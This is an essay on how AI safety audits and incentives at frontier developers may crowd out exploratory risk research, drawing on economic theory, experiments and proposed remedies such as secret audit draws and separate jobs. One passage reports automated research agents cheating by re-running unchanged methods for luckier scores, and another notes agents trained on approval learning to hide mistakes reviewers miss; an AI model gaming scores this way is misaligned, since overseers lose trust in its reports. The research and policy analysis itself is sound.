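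A regulator could learn more from six companies by randomising which topics it audits in each one. If each company's framework had ten topics, the regulator could draw half of the 60 company-topic pairs by lot for a deep audit, announce the draw in advance, and compare staff time on the chosen topics with staff time on the others. This would show how strongly attention follows an audit. It would not directly show what happened to research outside every topic, but a large shift of staff time between topics would make a loss there more plausible.

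A single company could get evidence sooner by studying rules it has already changed. Anthropic could compare what its evaluation teams did before and after October 2024, when it doubled the testing interval from three months to six. If the three-month deadline had been displacing better methods, the teams should have spent more time on methods afterwards. If they spent the time on products instead, the deadline had been protecting safety work. Anthropic could make the same comparison for ordinary security before and after February 2026. One company's history cannot rule out other causes, but the records probably exist, and they would test Karnofsky's account more directly than any argument about his motives.

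Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which would produce a useful public record. But once outsiders reward a company for its published research share, its managers have a reason to relabel routine work as research, and the figure becomes less informative. Researchers would do better to collect the data in confidence and publish only averages. With six companies, averages may not keep the data confidential, because a company that knows its own figures and can guess a few others could work out much of the rest.

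## Is exploratory risk research more exposed than other safety work?

Even with a complete record of research hours, a manager could not tell how valuable they were, because a careful search for unfamiliar dangers and an idle one can both end without a finding. The benefits of exploration also tend to come late. An odd result may make sense only when somebody sees it again in a later model, and by then the person who first noticed it may work elsewhere.

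In the two-task model, the problem arises because the principal cannot measure some of the work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows that rewards can discourage exploration even when the principal measures every result accurately, because new methods often fail at first.

### A known method and a new one

In the model, an agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can use a known method, try a new one, or idle. Everybody knows how often the known method works. The new method is less likely to work at first, but if it does, the agent has reason to think it is better than the known one. The principal sees the results but not how the agent got them.

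Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher makes one attempt a year for two years, and the known method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 50 per cent chance of never working, and otherwise succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its first attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success. If she tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure, she averages 1.02 successes, against 1.00 if she uses the known method throughout. The new method is worth trying only because she has a second year to use what she learned.

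Whether she tries it depends on which successes count towards her reward.

| What earns a reward | Expected rewarded successes, known method throughout | Expected rewarded successes, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Every success, with dismissal after a failed first year | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Success in the first year only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success in the second year only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

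The threat of dismissal is enough to reverse her choice. Rewarding only the second year favours exploration most and does not make idling attractive. If she does nothing in the first year and uses the known method in the second, she expects 0.50 rewarded successes. Exploring raises that by 0.12, so she will explore if the gain outweighs the extra effort.

Manso derives the cheapest contract that leads an agent to explore when both the known method and the new one take effort. The contract pays nothing for a success in the first period, partly because such a payment would favour the known method and partly because the second period reveals more about what the agent did in the first. It pays for a success that follows a failure, and for two successes in a row. An agent who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

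Sometimes the best contract pays for early failure. Suppose the known method works 80 per cent of the time, and the new one works 70 per cent of the time at first and 95 per cent after a success. Someone who tries the new method is then one and a half times as likely to fail in the first period as someone who uses the known method, but only slightly more likely to succeed twice. Early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes. Routine safety testing resembles the known method, since a team that runs a standard test nearly always delivers a score. But paying for failure also attracts people who do nothing, so the contract must also hold back a reward for later success.

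The agent must also trust the principal to keep the bargain. Manso proves that a series of one-period contracts works as well as a long-term contract when the principal wants a known method repeated. When the principal wants exploration, short contracts cost the principal more than a long-term one and sometimes cannot motivate exploration at all.

The model's assumption that everyone recognises a success when it comes fits AI safety badly. It is reasonable for a team that discovers a new danger, because other researchers can reproduce the finding. It fails for a team that correctly concludes there is nothing to find, or whose warning leads the company to change an AI model before anything goes wrong. Even if the company forgave such a team's early failures, it might see no later success to reward.

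### A lemonade stand and a medical institute

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested a contract like the one in the table's last row. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, which needed a very different recipe and price.

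One group earned a fixed wage, a second earned half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third earned half the profits from only the last 10 rounds. Each group had about 50 people. By the final round, more than 80 per cent of the third group were selling at the school, compared with 60 per cent of the fixed-wage group and 40 per cent of the group paid from all 20 rounds. The third group's lead over each of the others is statistically strong, but the evidence for a difference between the other two is weaker (p = 0.09).

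The fixed wage had a different drawback from the ordinary profit share. People on it explored a fair amount, but only 55 per cent kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent of the delayed-reward group. A fixed wage, the best contract in Holmström and Milgrom's remodelling example, removes the incentive to stick with the known method but gives no one a reason to search carefully.

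In two further groups on the delayed reward, the game ended after 10 rounds for anyone whose profits had fallen below a threshold. Only 45 per cent of the first group found the school. In the second, participants whose game ended early received about $2.50 in compensation, and 65 per cent of the group found the school. Ederer and Manso point out that the result depends on the threshold, which they set low enough for people to reach without exploring.

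The experiment's sessions lasted about an hour, and its designers had made sure that a better location existed. A researcher looking for unknown dangers has no such guarantee. A replication in China and the United States was still running in March 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect in scientific careers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, typically pays for a defined project for three to five years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, funds a person rather than a project, usually for five years at first. It lets researchers change direction, judges their first term leniently, and supports them for two more years if it decides to end their appointment.

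The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who had to win grants elsewhere, mostly from the NIH. Because the institute picks people who are already successful, a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues dropped scientists who had no plausible counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the appointees, then compared how each group's output changed.

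By the study's preferred estimates, appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. Appointees also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and appointees pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder comparing them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. Illinois will audit AI developers every year, and Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A safety project that took as long to show results would go through several audits and reports with little to report.

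The weighting corrects only for differences that appear in the scientists' records. The institute's judges may have chosen people who were about to take more risks under any funder. Azoulay and colleagues concede this, but argue that the extra failures are hard to explain if the institute merely picked the most talented people. This is a good reason to doubt that talent explains the results, but a committee that favored bold people would produce the same pattern. The appointees also had generous budgets, and they published no more per dollar of funding than the NIH's scientists.

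### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from universities and companies that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share about safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Of the safety papers, 94 per cent relied on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program can compute. Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with anti-Black racism, and they found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

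The 94 per cent figure does not show that measurable research displaced other work. A researcher can find a strange behaviour by chance and then use an automated metric to count how often it happens. The field also grew from about 35 safety papers in 2020 to about 1,290 in 2025. If 6 per cent of the 2025 papers used no automated metrics, that would be about 77 papers, more than twice the total number of safety papers in 2020. Conferences also choose which papers to accept, and a long search that found nothing makes a weak submission.

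Papers are a still weaker guide to what developers do internally. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62, after adjusting for shared authorship. It also raises the possibility that Google DeepMind deliberately publishes less for competitive reasons. These counts leave out unpublished work and budgets, so they cannot measure the share of a developer's safety spending that goes to exploration.

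### When research with a score becomes cheap

AI agents can now do some safety research, and their clearest success so far is on problems that come with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten familiar failures to fix, including sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen.

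Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose their own methods, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a fair contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is less open to dispute, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

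When the agents received a score after every attempt, they mostly stayed with familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the basic approach that dominates the published literature. This did no visible harm, since scores kept rising. When the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge model found novel, the winning method did much better in open-ended audits on one failure and worse on another. Chen and colleagues point out that where no benchmark exists, the agents have no score to improve.

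The rest of the work may be much harder to hand over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes research tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. These include deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, and much of exploratory risk research consists of such decisions. An agent that learns from human approval on these tasks learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss.

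Automating checkable research could free people for exploratory risk research or draw more of them away from it. In the earlier example, a company with 12 units of staff effort and a reward of 6 put 4 units into checkable safety work and 2 into hard-to-check work. Suppose automation lets each unit of checkable effort produce 50% more results. If outsiders value each further result less than the last, as in that example, the company needs fewer people for checkable work, and hard-to-check work rises to about 2.2 units. If every result instead brings a gain of 4, the company starts from the same division of staff, but each unit of checkable effort now brings 50% more gain, so checkable work grows to 8 units and hard-to-check work falls to zero.

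An audit with a fixed list of tests is closer to the first case, and promotion by number of results is closer to the second. Automation also makes finding a new failure more valuable, because once somebody has built a test for it, agents can look for a remedy at a few dollars an hour. A company benefits from this only if it still pays people to look for new failures.

### Can "exploratory" excuse poor work?

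A manager might worry that if failure brings no penalty, a lazy or untalented researcher can call any project exploratory. The careless notes of the people on a fixed wage suggest that this is reasonable. But tolerance of early failure can be temporary. The Howard Hughes institute ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent of the remaining ones at the second, when a scientist's achievements counted for much more.

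Publication partly addresses the objection, because other researchers can repeat the work and expose a weak method. It helps little when a search finds nothing or when a finding is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. If managers count papers, researchers also have a reason to choose questions that are sure to yield one.

Dated records written before the work begins can help reviewers assess searches that find nothing. In the automated study, each agent had to describe its method and reasons before training began, and could not change the description after seeing the score. The researchers also monitored the agents' work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Human teams could keep similar records, which would let a reviewer tell whether a team had searched and found nothing or had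 done little work. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the question was worth asking.

Expert reviewers can misjudge exploratory work. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and advised him to drop it. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would end his funding. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and the work later earned him a share of a Nobel prize. The case does not show how often such reviewers are wrong, because we are much less likely to hear about applicants who ignored similar advice and lost their grants.

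## How can rewards and audits be designed to reduce displacement?

Expert reviewers make mistakes, as Capecchi's did, but they are often the best option for a principal who wants good work that is hard to check. The principal can reduce the rewards that draw effort away from such work, or assign it to people who earn nothing from the checkable part. Other remedies bring more judgment into the reward through deeper reviews, inspectors with more discretion, or uncertainty about what an audit will cover. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from economic theory and from fields other than AI.

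### Weaker rewards for checkable work

The simplest remedy is to lower the reward for checkable work. In the staffing example with 12 units of effort, cutting the reward from 6 to 3 would reduce checkable safety work from 4 units to 2 and raise hard-to-check work from 2 units to 3. The remaining unit would go back to the company's products. This improves safety only if a unit of hard-to-check work is worth more than two units of checkable work.

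Limiting product work directly would prevent that loss. If a rule held product work at 6 units, a reward of 3 would produce 2.5 units of checkable work and 3.5 of hard-to-check work, so total safety work would stay at 6. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that bureaucracies rely on such limits because they cannot easily measure and reward what their staff do. A government would struggle to enforce such a limit at an AI company, but a board could reserve a share of the company's computing power for safety research.

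Some firms seem to choose weaker rewards when they care about work they cannot measure. Holmström and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Firms also preferred their own staff where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more. This fits the theory that unmeasured work calls for weaker rewards, because employees can be paid a salary while independent representatives depend on commission. But the researchers did not measure whether the salaried staff served customers better.

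How a principal counts failures matters as well as how heavily it punishes them. *Distortion by Audit*, by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, studied Chilean public bodies, which can buy goods through competitive auctions or direct contracts. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. A Cato Institute summary calls this "auditing by checklist" and explains that a procedure with more steps gives officials more chances to make a mistake. The audits led public bodies to hold fewer auctions, which reduced competition between suppliers and may have raised prices.

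The same could happen to a developer that writes a detailed safety framework. Suppose an auditor has a 2 per cent chance of finding a breach of any one promise. A framework with 10 specific promises then has an 18 per cent chance of at least one finding, and a framework with 25 has a 40 per cent chance. A company that fears findings will write the shorter framework. Auditors can reduce this pressure by judging how serious the failures are instead of counting them. The Illinois audit does this in part by leaving minor deviations out of the report.

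Weakening rewards is a poor choice for a company that would do little safety work without them. Regulators also can't fully control those rewards, since much of the pressure on developers comes from customers and courts. Managers have more control over rewards inside a company. A head of research can easily stop counting evaluations in performance reviews, although rivals who still pay for measurable output may then attract some of her staff.

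### Separate jobs

A school could pay one teacher a bonus for drilling grammar and another a fixed salary for teaching essays. The school could then make the bonus as large as it liked without reducing the time spent on essays. Holmström and Milgrom model this idea with two identical workers and many small tasks, where the employer decides who does each task and how strongly to reward it.

They first prove that the workers should never share responsibility for a task, because the principal would have to compensate both of them for the risk in its measure. Under Proposition 6, the best division gives one worker all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all the easiest. A task counts as hard to monitor if its measure is noisy relative to how strongly the measure responds to effort, and if the task takes little of a worker's attention. Proposition 7 adds that, even though the workers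 are identical, the one with the hard-to-monitor tasks should have weaker rewards and a lighter workload.

An example with invented numbers shows the gain from giving the two tasks to different people. Two researchers are each content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Beyond that, they would need more pay for each extra hour than for the last, and at least 8 in total for four extra hours. An hour of report writing is worth 4 to the company. If both researchers write reports and study models, and don't mind which they do, any bonus for reports will lead them to stop studying models. The company therefore pays no bonus and gets 40 hours of each task. If one researcher only writes reports, the company can pay her the full 4 for each hour. She then works 44 hours, and her colleague still does 40 hours of research. The extra reports are worth 16, which is 8 more than she needed to be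 paid for the extra hours.

Holmström and Milgrom concede that they exaggerate how freely a principal can divide tasks. A factory cannot make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when they are making the same clock. In AI safety, recording how a team tried to draw out a dangerous ability is hard to separate from the attempt itself. Separating the two would also lose a benefit Karnofsky described: people who understood the safeguards found weaknesses in them by writing the report.

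A more serious limit is that managers can still move people between separate jobs, even if individuals can't shift their own time. The company in the staffing example would divide its effort the same way whether each employee did a mixture of work or only one kind. If an outside reward makes reports more valuable, a manager will transfer a researcher to the reporting team, and the separation will protect only the researchers who remain. A board that wants to protect research therefore has to fix the size of the research team as well as its duties.

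### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal audit is an established way to separate checking from other work. An internal audit team examines a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have one. The European code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's processes for managing severe risks are adequate, but lets them choose who. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to keep an internal team to check their controls.

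*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which an internal audit team could work. A governance audit examines who can stop a release, how concerns reach the board and whether the company keeps its public commitments. A system audit examines access controls, monitoring and incident response. A model audit examines the AI model itself, including whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do.

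The three levels of audit differ in how much they compete with safety research for staff. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, which ordinary auditors already know how to handle. System audits can use people who audit computer security in other industries. Model audits need AI safety specialists, who are scarce, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways to misuse a model. Giving audits to separate staff should therefore prevent displacement best in governance and security, and worst in the tests that depend most on expert judgment.

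A company that relied only on the cheaper levels could easily be misled. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that had a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but attackers exploited a known weakness that it had left unpatched. A governance audit might have found the documents in good order.

If a company recruits model auditors from its own safety teams, they should not judge controls they recently helped to design. An auditor may therefore have to wait before she can audit the work she knows best, and the research team has already lost her. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. This lets several companies share scarce specialists, but it doesn't increase the number of specialists.

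Audits also take up the time of the staff being audited, who sit for interviews, find documents, walk auditors through their procedures and then report on whether they have fixed the problems. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits divert attention from core safety work, and they suggest holding quarterly or half-yearly audits only in the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about its three-monthly evaluations. A yearly audit suits governance, which changes slowly, but its findings about models may be out of date within months.

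In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond particular technical questions to cover the company's governance as a whole. Any claim about whether the new internal teams will protect research or compete with it is therefore still a prediction.

### Deep review for those who pass the checklist

A principal can also use the reward to make the two tasks complements. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposed that the principal examine the harder-to-measure task only if the result on the easily measured one is good. The agent then has a reason to do well on the easily measured task, because that leads to the examination, and a reason to do the harder-to-measure work well, because the agent benefits from the examination only if that work is good.

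Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between a checklist and a piece of research, and each unit spent on a task raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points, starting from zero. If the principal pays only for a successful checklist, the agent puts all 10 units into the checklist. If the principal instead pays only when the checklist succeeds and an expert review then finds the research good, putting all 10 units into one task earns nothing. The agent does best by putting 5 units into each, which gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. The principal needs the review only when the checklist succeeds, which happens half the time.

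However, the agent's average pay has fallen from 10 to 2.5, so the principal may have to offer more to keep the agent. Paying 40 for joint success restores the average to 10, but the agent then receives 40 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. An agent who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept that uncertainty.

This is why the agent's attitude to risk matters in the full theory, where the reward is gentler. The agent gets some pay for a good checklist result, more if the review goes well and less if it goes badly. The remedy is best for the principal if each task's result depends only on luck and the effort spent on that task, and if the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as the agent gets richer. Formally, the agent's absolute prudence must be more than three times its absolute risk aversion. If an agent values an amount of money z at z^(1−ω), where a larger ω means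 a stronger dislike of risk, the condition holds only when ω is below 0.5. It fails in Holmström and Milgrom's model, which assumes that the agent's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth.

A large AI company may come closer to meeting this condition than an individual employee, because its shareholders can spread their risks. That would change if a bad review could keep its main product off the market.

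The remedy also depends on a review that can tell good research from bad. If the review were a coin toss half the time and accurate otherwise, the agent would put 7.5 units into the checklist and 2.5 into research. If it were a coin toss two-thirds of the time, all 10 units would go into the checklist. Expert opinion may be accurate enough for a threat model, but it is less likely to be for a year of exploratory research, where reviewers also have to forgive early failure.

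Inspectors usually do the opposite and look harder at poor performers. In the example, suppose the principal reviews the research only when the checklist fails, and withholds the payment of 10 only if the research is also bad. An agent who splits effort equally is paid three-quarters of the time, while one who puts it all into the checklist is always paid. This rule rewards the agent for neglecting research.

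But a regulator cannot ignore a dangerous company because its records are poor. The reward for succeeding at both tasks balances the effort, and skipping the review after a failed checklist only saves money. A regulator could therefore review every developer and still reserve the reward for those that do well on both tasks, though this would require twice as many reviews in the example.

*Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001) extended the idea to an agent with two principals, such as a company that answers to shareholders and a regulator. Competing principals normally weaken each other's incentives. The economist Avinash Dixit found that, in a model like Holmström and Milgrom's, the total reward equals what a single principal would offer divided by the number of principals. If one principal rewards the measured task and the other reviews the second task only after a good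 result on the first, each principal's reward encourages both kinds of work. The principals must agree in advance on who does what, and both must be able to see the measured result.

Sinclair-Desgagné wrote in 2001 that Delaware and Pennsylvania were trying inspections of this kind to reduce industrial accidents, and called the first results promising. These results are only slight evidence, and the case for this remedy rests mostly on theory.

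The remedy could be applied to liability. Under American sentencing guidelines dating from 1991, a convicted company could reduce its range of possible fines by as much as 80 per cent if it had an effective compliance programme. But a company can more easily prove that it has a programme than that the programme works. California's new law on auditors raises the same issue, because an audit can help reduce a developer's liability. A state could grant the reduction only to developers that pass an audit of their records and then satisfy independent experts that their threat models are sound.

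### Discretion for inspectors

A regulator can let inspectors decide where to look instead of giving them a schedule. The best evidence on this comes from *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), which describes an experiment on industrial pollution run with an environmental regulator in India. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The other plants continued to receive only the inspections the regulator chose to make.

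The experiment improved the checkable measures. Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the worst polluters, and the plants complied only slightly better. Inspectors who chose their own targets had concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year while half of all plants got fewer than one.

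Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose its targets. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment alone showed that the extra inspections had a weak effect, but the threefold difference also depends on the model. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the programme cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

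The inspectors did well even though the regulator had poor information about plants, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. For AI developers, this suggests giving inspectors more information as well as more freedom. Auditors could choose which teams to visit using incident reports and the anonymous complaints that Illinois requires companies to accept.

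The experiment is less informative about judgment. The Indian inspectors had discretion over which plants to visit, and once there they could measure the pollution. An auditor of a frontier developer may know which threat model to examine but be unable to tell whether it omits the main danger. Discretion should therefore help most with safety work, such as security, that experts can check but don't have time to check everywhere.

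Placing outside evaluators inside a company would give them both discretion and better information. An evaluator who spends months there can attend meetings, notice which results worry the researchers, and ask for another test without negotiating access each time. She could also judge work in progress, as an auditor at the third AI Assurance Level would, instead of relying on finished documents. The company would gain less by polishing a report, since she would have seen the work behind it.

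But an embedded evaluator depends on the goodwill of the people around her, may hope to work for the company later, and may come to share its assumptions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Both rules would help here, although neither would stop an evaluator from coming to like her colleagues. Evaluators who could do this job well would also be the ones safety teams most want to hire.

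Discretion also has a legal drawback, because a company can check whether an inspector followed a list but will find it harder to contest a judgment that its research was unimaginative. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. This would not protect a company from an evaluator with poor judgment about research.

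### Uncertainty about which criteria will count

Students who don't know what will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that Jeremy Bentham recommended this approach for civil service exams in 1830, and works out when this kind of uncertainty benefits a principal. In the paper's model, an agent has two tasks and knows which one is easier for him. The principal doesn't know, and wants a balance of both. If the agent knows how much each task will pay, he puts too much effort into the easier one. The principal can instead announce two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the agent has done the work.

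Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between two topics. Each unit produces 1.2 units of measured results on the easier topic and 1 on the other. If results on both topics earn the same reward, the developer puts all 10 units into the easier one. Now suppose only one topic will count, and a fair coin will decide which after the work is done. A developer that cares only about its average reward still puts everything into the easier topic. A risk-averse developer that values a reward at its square root spends about 5.5 units on the easier topic and 4.5 on the other, to avoid ending up with nothing.

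Ederer and colleagues prove that some predictable reward is always better than an uncertain one if the agent knows nothing that the principal doesn't, isn't risk-averse enough, or works for a principal who doesn't need much balance between tasks. In some other cases an uncertain reward beats every predictable one, such as when the agent finds one task only slightly easier than the other, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate. But uncertain rewards expose the agent to more risk, and the principal has to pay him for bearing it.

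The deep review and the uncertain criteria therefore suit different companies. Deeply reviewing only successful developers costs least when they care little about risk, but uncertain criteria don't affect such companies. A small developer that one bad audit could ruin would respond more to uncertain criteria than a large one with many sources of revenue.

A state could apply this by drawing a few topics from each developer's framework for deep audit every year, but only after the year's records were complete. The draw has to stay secret until then so that staff can't shift their effort to the chosen topics. The lottery described earlier for studying displacement could use the same topics, but the regulator has to announce that draw in advance to see whether staff shift their effort in response.

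Auditors can publish their method while keeping the specific questions secret. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are transparent and reproducible where possible, and for criteria that companies cannot game. An exam with a published syllabus and secret questions meets both demands. An audit designed this way also avoids the unfairness of a law that leaves companies guessing about what it requires, because companies know all their duties and only the draw of which ones to check is secret.

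Selecting work for assessment at random spreads effort only across work that could be selected and then judged. If a framework has ten checkable topics, random selection among them may stop a company from concentrating on three, but exploratory risk research outside the framework still goes unrewarded. Including that research in the selection would again require a reviewer who can recognise good research.

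The evidence that uncertain criteria reduce manipulation is mostly indirect. Ederer and colleagues describe how the magazine U.S. News published the weights in its ranking of American law schools, and schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates. This shows that predictable criteria invite manipulation, which is a reason for anyone who grades AI companies to be careful about publishing exact weights. It does not show how much uncertain criteria would reduce manipulation.

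### What auditors themselves gain from easy items

Deep reviews, discretion and secret criteria all depend on auditors doing hard-to-check work well, but auditors also face a multi-task problem. A client or regulator can confirm that an auditor completed a checklist and delivered the report on time, but cannot easily tell whether the auditor thought hard about what the checklist left out.

Fixed items are also easy to defend and quick to check. If an accident follows a clean audit, an auditor can more easily produce a completed list than explain why a judgment was reasonable. If the list takes 80 hours and a careful reading of the threat model takes another 20, an auditor who skips the reading can charge a fifth less for the same certificate.

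Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks competition would push auditors in this direction. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he criticises proposals for government-licensed private bodies to certify AI developers and for certified developers to get some protection from liability. He expects these bodies to apply the minimum rules while competing on speed and cost. His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency's staff doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to another. The penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

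The analogy has limits. Scholl argues that buyers of buildings often want strict fire codes, while some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor. A large customer with its own legal exposure may well want a strict one, but much of the harm that certification is meant to prevent would fall on people who are not customers and do not choose the auditor.

The Illinois ban on tying an auditor's payment to the result removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but it does not by itself stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, but Scholl points out that auditors who get clients this way have no commercial reason to develop better tests. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving better auditors more places in the draw, if it could tell which ones were better.

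Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This supervisor could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. But if it mainly inspected their files, auditors would learn to keep good files without necessarily doing better audits. It would learn more by having a second team repeat a few audits from the beginning, without seeing the first team's conclusions. Any serious omission the second team found would count against the first. Repeating one audit in ten would raise the total cost by about a tenth.

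Even a repeated audit cannot detect a danger that both teams overlook. It also requires more of the specialists whom companies, their internal audit teams and outside auditors are already trying to hire.

### Matching remedies to conditions

Some of these remedies work at different levels and can be combined. A regulator could reward a developer only if it did well on both its records and an expert review, while the developer's managers kept report writing and research in separate jobs. The joint reward would give managers a reason not to move researchers onto report writing, which separate jobs alone do not. Combining a strict checklist and fines for every breach with a demand for detailed frameworks would be riskier, since companies could avoid the fines by promising less.

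| Remedy | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that defeat it | Main cost | Possible use at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards for checkable work | Staff already do valuable hard-to-check work, and the two kinds compete | The company does little safety work unprompted, or rivals poach staff by paying for measured output | Less checkable work | Leave evaluation counts out of performance reviews; judge serious failures instead of counting breaches |
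| Separate jobs | Different people can do the checkable work, and the research team's size is protected | Both jobs need the same experts, or writing the record is part of the judgment | Coordination, and less learning from writing reports | Internal audits of governance and security by professional auditors |
| Deep review after a good checklist result | Reviewers can tell good work from bad, and the company minds risk little | Reviews are close to a coin toss | Riskier rewards; weak companies escape review unless the regulator pays for more | Reduce liability only after a good records audit and a good expert review |
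| Discretion for inspectors | Inspectors have useful information and are independent | Information is very poor, or inspectors grow too close to the company | Less predictable and harder to contest | Outside evaluators inside the company who can follow up odd results |
| Uncertain criteria | The company dislikes risk, and an auditor can judge any topic once it is drawn | The company minds risk little, or the neglected work is outside the draw | More risk for the company | Secret draw of framework topics after the year's records are complete |
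| Repeating some audits | Enough qualified auditors exist for a second team | Both teams share the same blind spots | Extra audits and scarce specialists | A supervisor repeats a sample of audits without seeing the first results |
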